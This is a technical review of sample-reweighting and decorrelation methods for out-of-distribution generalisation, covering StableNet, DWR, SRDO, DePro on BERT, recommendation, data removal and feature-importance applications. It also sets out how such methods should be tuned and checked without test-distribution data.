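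One response is to decorrelate larger units, as StableGNN does for neural networks that process graphs such as molecules. It groups nodes into substructures, then learns sample weights to decorrelate the groups. OOD-GNN instead applies random Fourier features to the dimensions of the graph representation, as StableNet does for images. Grouping helps only if the groups separate stable from unstable information.

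### An ablation in text classification

A useful test of the objection compares the same network with and without the weights. Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* for DePro, which fine-tunes BERT with StableNet-style weights. DePro also has a "purification" step, which encourages a sentence's representation to keep information from the words that most affect the loss.

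They used two tasks, MNLI and FEVER. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often predict that it follows when the sentences share many words, and the HANS test set contains cases where this shortcut fails. In FEVER, the model checks a claim against evidence, and two "symmetric" test sets counter known shortcuts. The table shows accuracies averaged over five random seeds.

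| Test set | BERT | Purification only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.3 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| MNLI-hard | 75.9 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| HANS | 61.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| FEVER, ordinary | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| FEVER Symmetric, version 1 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| FEVER Symmetric, version 2 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 69.2 |

The weights alone raised accuracy by 7.6 points on HANS and by 9.1 points on the first symmetric set. They lowered it by 1.7 and 1.8 points on the two ordinary test sets, as one would expect if the model relied less on shortcuts that work in training. Purification alone produced smaller gains and did not lower accuracy on the ordinary sets. For comparison, a method that reweights examples using prior knowledge of the shortcut reached 69.2% on HANS.

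This is good evidence that weights can change the predictions of a large network in practice. It is consistent with the theory about very long training, since BERT usually trains for only a few epochs. Dou and colleagues report that results vary a lot between seeds but give no measure of spread, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The ablation also does not establish whether decorrelation causes the gain. The dependence between features fell during DePro's training and barely fell in the baseline, which supports that explanation. However, Dou and colleagues print the same weighted covariance formula as the StableNet paper, and weights that make the features exactly independent generally do not minimise it. Shuffling the weights, as suggested for StableNet, would help to settle the question.

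### Recommendation and data removal

Applications in other areas provide weaker evidence. *Mining Stable Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2023) addresses shopping recommendations based on product images and descriptions. A customer may buy T-shirts because of their brand, while the recommender learns to suggest similar-looking shirts from other brands. The paper's method, MODEST, aims to decorrelate the whole image representation from the whole text representation, so it doesn't have to treat each dimension as a separate concept.

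Adding MODEST to four existing recommenders raised their recall, the share of a user's test items that appeared among the top 20 suggestions. On random splits of Amazon data, average recall rose by 3.1% to 22.1%, depending on the recommender. When the test items had unusual combinations of image and text, it rose by 9.8% to 27.2%. All four recommenders gained more on the unusual items, as one would expect if the decorrelation worked. These percentages are relative, and recall was low to begin with. One of the largest increases was from 0.051 to 0.070.

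The mechanism differs from stable learning, though. MODEST computes its dependence score separately for each product, comparing the coordinates of the product's image vector with those of its text vector, but independence between two features can only be measured across many products. The score as printed also falls to zero as a product's weight falls to zero, and nothing keeps the average weight at one. Minimising the score therefore mainly lowers the weights, by different amounts for different products.

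For two of the recommenders, the learned weights lay between about 0.8 and 1. Weights in that range can reduce a strong correlation only slightly. If two binary features agreed in 80% of cases, giving those cases a weight of 0.8 and the others a weight of 1 would lower their correlation only from 0.60 to 0.52. Weights below one also strengthen the recommender's L2 penalty relative to the prediction loss. Giving every product the same reduced weight would show whether this stronger relative penalty explains part of the gain.

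Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models*, use StableNet-style weights to try to erase the influence of particular training examples, such as the records of a customer who asks for deletion, without retraining the whole network. Their method, DecoRemoval, learns decorrelating weights, adds a random term to the loss and then adjusts the last layer to remove the examples' influence.

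After removing 1,000 MNIST examples, DecoRemoval was 49.0% accurate on a shifted test set, compared with 51.8% for full retraining and 43.1% to 47.3% for five other removal methods. Yang, Tao and colleagues do not report results for a version without the weights, so it is unknown how much of its advantage over the other removal methods comes from the weights. On an ordinary MNIST test set, DecoRemoval reached 95.8% and three of the other methods reached 92.0% to 94.2%, which suggests that its advantage is not specific to distribution shift.

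The shifted test is also a poor match for stable learning because it violates the covariate shift assumption. The researchers took 10% of the samples from one class and used them as test data for another, so a classifier that recognised those samples correctly would lose accuracy.

Decorrelating weights make it harder to remove a training example's influence. Each example affects the weights of the others, and the last-layer update, as printed, does not relearn those weights after a deletion. Some of the deleted example's influence may therefore remain.

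### Penalising the representation instead

One can also decorrelate features by penalising dependence in the network's own loss, with every image weighted equally. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation*, propose a method of this kind, PFDL, which alternates between two steps for each batch:

1. Train an auxiliary network to predict each dimension of the representation from all the others.
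2. Hold the auxiliary network fixed and train the image classifier on its usual loss plus a penalty. The penalty is high when the predicted part of a dimension correlates with the other dimensions.

The auxiliary network is unnecessary after training. Guo and colleagues argue that sample weighting scales badly because it needs one parameter per training image. This is true of DWR, but StableNet avoids the problem by keeping a memory of recent batches. A clearer advantage of the penalty is that it leaves the effective sample size unchanged and does not need the data to contain rare combinations.

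However, the zero-coefficient theorem does not apply to a decorrelation penalty, because the penalty does not change the training distribution. The network can satisfy the penalty by changing coordinates. In the example with D and W, switching to Z₁ and Z₂ removes all the dependence without changing the classifier's predictions. StableNet does not reward the network for such a change, because the network's own loss omits the dependence score. A penalty may also suppress useful features that naturally occur together.

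The experiments do not show that PFDL's penalty works better than weights. Guo and colleagues trained on NICO with one context five times as common as each of the others and varied this ratio at test time. PFDL was 7.2 points more accurate than DWR when the test ratio matched training and 5.7 points more accurate when it was reversed. A method that removed spurious correlations should have a larger advantage when the ratio is reversed. PFDL used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and the comparison does not include a ResNet-50 trained without the penalty, so a stronger network could explain the whole difference.

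On Coloured MNIST, adding PFDL to invariant risk minimisation changed test accuracy from 66.9% to 67.5%, well within the reported variation.

Dou and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing DePro's weights with a β-VAE, an auto-encoder whose loss encourages independent dimensions. The weights gave higher accuracy than the β-VAE on both HANS (70.3% against 67.3%) and the second FEVER symmetric set (69.2% against 65.9%). Dou and colleagues attribute the difference to the β-VAE's compression, which can discard information the classifier needs. PFDL's penalty does not compress the representation, so this result favours weights over only one form of penalty.

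## Tuning and testing without data from the test distribution

Every weighting method has settings that the analyst must choose, such as the strength of DWR's penalties or the structure of SRDO's classifier. Analysts usually choose settings by cross-validation, in which they fit the model on part of the training data, measure its error on the rest, and keep the settings with the lowest error. But the held-out rows contain the same spurious correlations as the rows used for fitting, so cross-validation favors models that rely on them.

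### Why ordinary cross-validation picks the wrong settings

In the eight-cell example, suppose a setting controls r, the share of the total weight that goes to the rare rows, where V contradicts S₁S₂. Equal weights give r = 10%, and exact weights give r = 50%. The regression's coefficient on V is 1 − 2r. The table shows the mean squared error on held-out training rows, measured in three ways, and the error in the reversed environment.

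| Weight on rare rows | Coefficient on V | Held-out error, rows count equally | Held-out error, each setting's own weights | Held-out error, exact weights throughout | Error in the reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 2.92 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary validation selects equal weights, which remove none of the dependence between the covariates. Scoring each setting with the weights it produces is worse, because this selects weights that ignore the rare rows entirely. The analyst finds the right setting only by scoring every candidate on the held-out rows with the exact independence weights.

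In practice the exact weights are unknown. The analyst can estimate one set of weights with a flexible classifier before comparing any settings, then use those same weights to evaluate every setting. The comparison will miss any dependence that the classifier missed. Weighting also makes the comparison noisier, because with the exact weights 1,000 held-out rows have an effective sample size of only 360.

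Another option is to hold out a whole group, such as the most recent year or one region. This requires a column that defines the groups, but only for validation, and a large enough shift in the held-out group. If V matches S₁S₂ in 80% of cases in that group, the unweighted model's error would be 0.68 and the weighted model's would be 1, so the analyst would choose the unweighted model, which fails badly in the reversed environment.

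The selection rule can matter a lot, as research on image classifiers shows. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven benchmarks, fourteen algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. The rules validate on held-out examples from the training environments, on a whole training environment left out of the fit, or on examples from the test environment itself. Under each rule, no algorithm beat plain training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

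*SAND-mask* (2021) reports average accuracies of 66.6% and 68.7% for plain training under two rules for selecting settings. Changing the rule moved the average by more than any algorithm did, and on one of the seven benchmarks it made a difference of 6.9 points. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* argues that an algorithm without such a rule is incomplete.

### How researchers chose the settings in published tests

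For SRDO's tests on real data, Shen and colleagues tuned the lasso and the other competing methods by cross-validation within the training group, so the other groups did not influence those settings. Cross-validation may still have favoured penalties that suited the training group but were too weak for the others. Shen and colleagues give no separate rule for choosing SRDO's classifier.

In their synthetic tests, Yu and colleagues chose most hyperparameters on validation data split off from the training data. The exception was the number of weight sets to average, which they fixed at ten everywhere after seeing the prediction error level off in one synthetic setting.

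It is less clear how Zhang and colleagues tuned StableNet. They list fixed values and describe splitting the source images into training and validation sets, but they do not clearly explain which results guided their choices. They warn in their documentation that StableNet needs careful tuning. They ran three of the competing methods, JiGen, DG-MMLD and RSC, with the settings that those methods' developers had published. If they tuned StableNet for the unbalanced tests and did not tune its competitors, part of its lead could come from tuning.

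In the CRLR image experiments of 2017, the researchers validated on a fourth context absent from the training images. A validation set from an unseen context is more informative than held-out training images, but an analyst without environment labels does not have such a set.

Choosing settings by their test error makes the final result look too good, even if every setting performs equally well. Suppose 625 combinations of settings, the number that DWR's developers tried, have the same true error, and their measured errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest measured error would then be about 0.03 below the true error. An analyst with data from several groups should use some groups to choose the settings and keep the others for a single final test.

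### Five checks, in order

The first three checks use only the covariates, so an analyst can improve the weights without looking at the outcomes. The last two require a fitted model.

#### Weighted correlations

The analyst computes the correlation between every two covariates before and after weighting. A bad result is a large correlation that weighting has barely reduced, or one that weighting has created. Independent covariates would still have chance correlations of about 1/√n_eff, which is 0.05 for an effective sample of 360. DWR minimises the covariances directly, so its correlations on the training rows should be much smaller than this. SRDO's weight function also gives weights to new rows, so the analyst can repeat the check on rows the classifier has not seen.

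This check misses non-linear and three-way dependence, so equal weights pass it in the eight-cell example.

#### A classifier on real and shuffled rows

For the second check, the analyst trains a new classifier to distinguish the weighted real rows from artificial, column-shuffled ones, as in SRDO but with the weights already fixed. Some precautions are necessary:

- The artificial table should draw each column's values in proportion to the weights. Otherwise the classifier may only notice that weighting has changed a covariate's average.
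- The classifier should be of a different kind from the one that SRDO used, because a similar one could miss the same dependence.
- The accuracy should come from rows outside the classifier's training set, with each real row counted according to its weight.

Accuracy clearly above 50% is a bad result. In the eight-cell example, with equal numbers of real and artificial rows, a classifier that can represent the product S₁S₂ would be 70% accurate under equal weights and 50% accurate under exact weights.

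The check can also reveal combinations of covariate values that never occur in the real data. If 5% of the artificial rows have such combinations, the best classifier is right at least 52.5% of the time. Better weights will not solve this problem, so the analyst needs more data or fewer covariates.

An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, because the classifier may be too simple or the sample too small to detect any remaining dependence between the covariates.

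#### Effective sample size

A low effective sample size means that a few rows dominate the fit. Fröhlich and colleagues set a minimum in advance, as a share of the data. They cap the largest weights, spread the excess evenly over the other rows, and use the highest cap that keeps the effective sample size above that minimum.

With a minimum effective sample size of 50% in the eight-cell example, the weights would be 4 for the rare rows and 0.667 for the common ones, and the coefficient on V would be 0.2. The analyst should repeat the first two checks after applying a minimum, because a high effective sample size does not show that the weights have removed any dependence.

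#### Coefficients across seeds

The analyst repeats the weighting and the regression with several random seeds. The results are suspect if a coefficient changes sign between runs, or if its spread across runs is larger than its estimated standard error. For methods that select covariates, the results are also suspect if the selection differs each time.

This check is only useful if the runs start from different weights. The original DWR starts with every weight equal to one, so repeated runs agree automatically. Yu and colleagues drew DWR's starting weights from a normal distribution. Even then, the runs can agree and still share an error, such as a dependence the method does not target.

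#### Error on held-out groups

Finally, the analyst compares the weighted and unweighted models on groups formed by time, place or age. Both should belong to the same model class, so that the weights are the only difference. If weighting helps, its advantage should be largest in the groups that differ most from the training data. It is a bad result if the weighted model is less accurate than the unweighted one on groups similar to the training data and no more accurate on groups that differ from it.

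The average can hide a severe failure in one group, so the analyst should also check the error in the worst group. Small differences in stability error mean little when there are few groups. With six groups and roughly normal variation between them, the standard deviation of the errors is uncertain by about a third.

Testing on held-out groups cannot reveal a shift that has not yet happened. A rise in error is also not enough to identify the cause. The relation between the outcome and the covariates may have changed, in which case decorrelation is the wrong remedy.

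### House prices, advertising and survival

Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on houses sold in King County, Washington, between May 2014 and May 2015. The data have 16 covariates, including floor area and the number of bedrooms. They grouped the houses into six periods by year built, trained on the first period, 1900 to 1919, and tested on all six.

SRDO combined with ordinary least squares had the lowest average error and stability error of the methods compared. It was about as accurate as the others in the first two periods and much more accurate in the last four. The lasso and the elastic net, a related penalised regression, also did clearly better than ordinary least squares alone. Shen and colleagues present these results in charts without exact values.

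The six-period average includes the training period, where there is no shift. A larger complication is that the year of construction is a covariate, so every test house from a later period has a value that never occurs in training, which violates positivity. If the fitted effect of one year were wrong by $500, the error for a house built in 2010 would differ by $50,000 from the error for one built in 1910. SRDO's advantage is useful evidence about extrapolation on this dataset, but the theory of independence weights does not fully explain it.

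Yu and colleagues trained on the same first period and tested only on the other five. Averaging several sets of weights reduced the error of the existing weighting methods in most cases. In a test of income prediction, they trained on white women and tested on the nine other combinations of race and sex. Averaging helped most for the five groups of men.

SRDO's second real dataset came from the WeChat advertising campaign and had 56 covariates for each user. Shen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on users aged 20 to 29 and tested it on five age groups: 20 to 29, 30 to 39, 40 to 49, 50 to 59, and 60 or over. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "like" above a randomly chosen "dislike".

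All the methods were generally less accurate outside the training group. SRDO helped most where the shift was large, but its overall improvement was moderate. Shen and colleagues suggest this was because the covariates were less correlated than in the housing data, so the weights had less to correct. Age was also a covariate here, so the older groups again lay outside the training range.

In the earlier test of DGBR on WeChat data, differences in the share of likes affected the stability error. AUC avoids this problem because it does not change when only that share changes. But a model can get a perfect AUC by ranking users correctly even if its predicted probabilities are far too high, which matters to an advertiser who uses those probabilities to set a budget.

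Stable Cox regression (2024) extends stable learning to survival data, such as the time until a patient dies or a tumour returns. A Cox model estimates how the covariates multiply the risk of the event at each moment. Some patients leave a study before the event happens, which creates a problem for weighting that ordinary regression does not have.

Suppose the weights make hospital independent of disease severity at the start of a study, and hospital has no effect on survival. If severely ill patients then drop out early at one hospital but not at another, hospital and severity become related among the patients who remain. A misspecified Cox model can then estimate an effect of hospital that doesn't exist. Besides testing the model on hospitals left out of the training data, an analyst should therefore recheck the weighted correlations at later dates among the patients still under observation.

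### Decorrelation for explanation

Weights can also help explain a model. Researchers often rank covariates by importance, for example by how much each one contributes to the predictions of a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Correlation between covariates can make these rankings misleading.

Fröhlich and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and three irrelevant covariates have a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, with X₂ and with one another. Each irrelevant covariate then has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for X₁ and X₂, so a random forest gave the irrelevant covariates the highest importance.

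Their remedy, local sample weighting (losaw), decorrelates one covariate at a time from all the others. For covariate j, the weight is

$$w_j(x)=\frac{P(x_j)}{P(x_j\mid x_{-j})},$$

where x₋ⱼ stands for the other covariates. This is the weighting for a single treatment from causal inference. It leaves the correlations among the other covariates in place, so it can use up much less data than decorrelating everything.

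A decision tree repeatedly divides the data into two groups according to the value of one covariate. At each division, losaw computes separate weights for every candidate covariate. It then chooses the covariate and dividing point that remove the largest share of the weighted variance in the outcome.

When training a neural network, the algorithm selects one covariate at random at each step, favouring those that currently influence the predictions most. It then draws a batch of examples in proportion to that covariate's weights.

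The table shows simulations with 100 covariates in which the outcome was again X₁ + X₂ plus a little noise. The two relevant covariates had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with an irrelevant one. The ranking score is 1 when both relevant covariates rank above all the others. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains on test data with independent covariates.

| Covariates | Rows | Ranking score, random forest | Ranking score, losaw | R², random forest | R², losaw |
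|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 | 0.315 | 0.516 |
| Continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 | 0.445 | 0.668 |
| Discrete | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.265 | 0.358 |
| Discrete | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.787 |

A score of 0.417 results when one irrelevant covariate ranks above both relevant ones. The ordinary forest's score did not improve with ten times as many rows, but losaw ranked the discrete covariates almost perfectly in the larger sample. In these four cases, the two methods' R² differed by at most 0.004 on test data like the training data. When the relevant covariates were not correlated with each other, both methods ranked them almost perfectly.

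Results for neural networks were mixed. With 1,000 covariates and an outcome made up of interactions, losaw raised the ranking score from 0.970 to 0.983 and R² on independent covariates from 0.128 to 0.138. When the outcome was a sum of separate threshold effects, it lowered that R² from 0.106 to 0.068. Fröhlich and colleagues did not systematically tune the networks, which may account for some of the differences.

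The method's main setting is the minimum effective sample size, which the researchers fixed at 25% of the rows for forests and 20% for networks. Lowering the minimum improved identification of the relevant covariates but slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. Cross-validation would therefore tend to choose too high a minimum for an analyst whose aim is explanation. All the tests were simulations, so the researchers knew which covariates mattered. With real data, an analyst would need experiments or outside knowledge to judge the ranking of covariates.

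### Independent tests of StableNet

A brief search found no evaluation of StableNet by an independent group that tuned all methods under common rules. The original DomainBed study predates StableNet, but its figures for plain training are still a useful comparison with those of Zhang and colleagues. The DomainBed figures in the table are those listed in *SAND-mask*.

| Training method | Network | PACS, balanced | VLCS, balanced |
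|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 79.90 | 72.48 |
| StableNet, Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 84.69 | 77.65 |
| Plain training, DomainBed | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 77.5 |

Plain training in DomainBed was about as accurate as StableNet. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* suggests that plain training did well there partly because of a larger network, more varied versions of the training images and careful tuning. Such changes can produce gains as large as StableNet's. No result in the table combines StableNet with the larger network, so we can't tell from it whether StableNet would improve that network too.

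*NICO++* (2022) describes a larger successor to the NICO image collection and compares methods using ResNet-50, training on six contexts and testing on the others. It reports that the current methods StableNet, CORAL and EoA are effective but still far from the best achievable accuracy. The benchmark appears to come largely from the group that developed StableNet, so it is not an independent test.

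Other results on the same images give reason for caution about methods with a similar reputation. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), CORAL averaged 79.5% with a pretrained network, compared with 79.6% for plain training. With a ResNet-50 trained from random parameters, CORAL averaged 48.9% and plain training 49.1%. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters during training, did better than plain training in both cases, with 80.8% for the pretrained network and 55.3% from random parameters.

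RSC, which was often StableNet's closest competitor, was 5.9 points more accurate than plain training in the tests by Zhang and colleagues on the original NICO images. On NICO++ with the pretrained network, its advantage was only 0.1 points. The two tests used different networks and proportions of contexts, so the smaller figure does not make the larger one wrong, but it shows that a 5.9-point advantage may not carry over to another test.

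Tuning alone can also change how methods rank. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) reports that adjusting the learning-rate schedule, which sets how step size changes during training, often helped more than choosing a better algorithm. Its method had state-of-the-art results with its own tuning but ranked only among the top four under DomainBed's rules.

*Wild-Tab* (2023) compares ten methods for handling distribution shift on three industrial tabular regression datasets, with tasks such as predicting weather and power consumption. Many of the methods lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and plain training rivalled the best of them. An analyst considering DWR or SRDO should therefore tune an unweighted model just as carefully before crediting any improvement to the weights.
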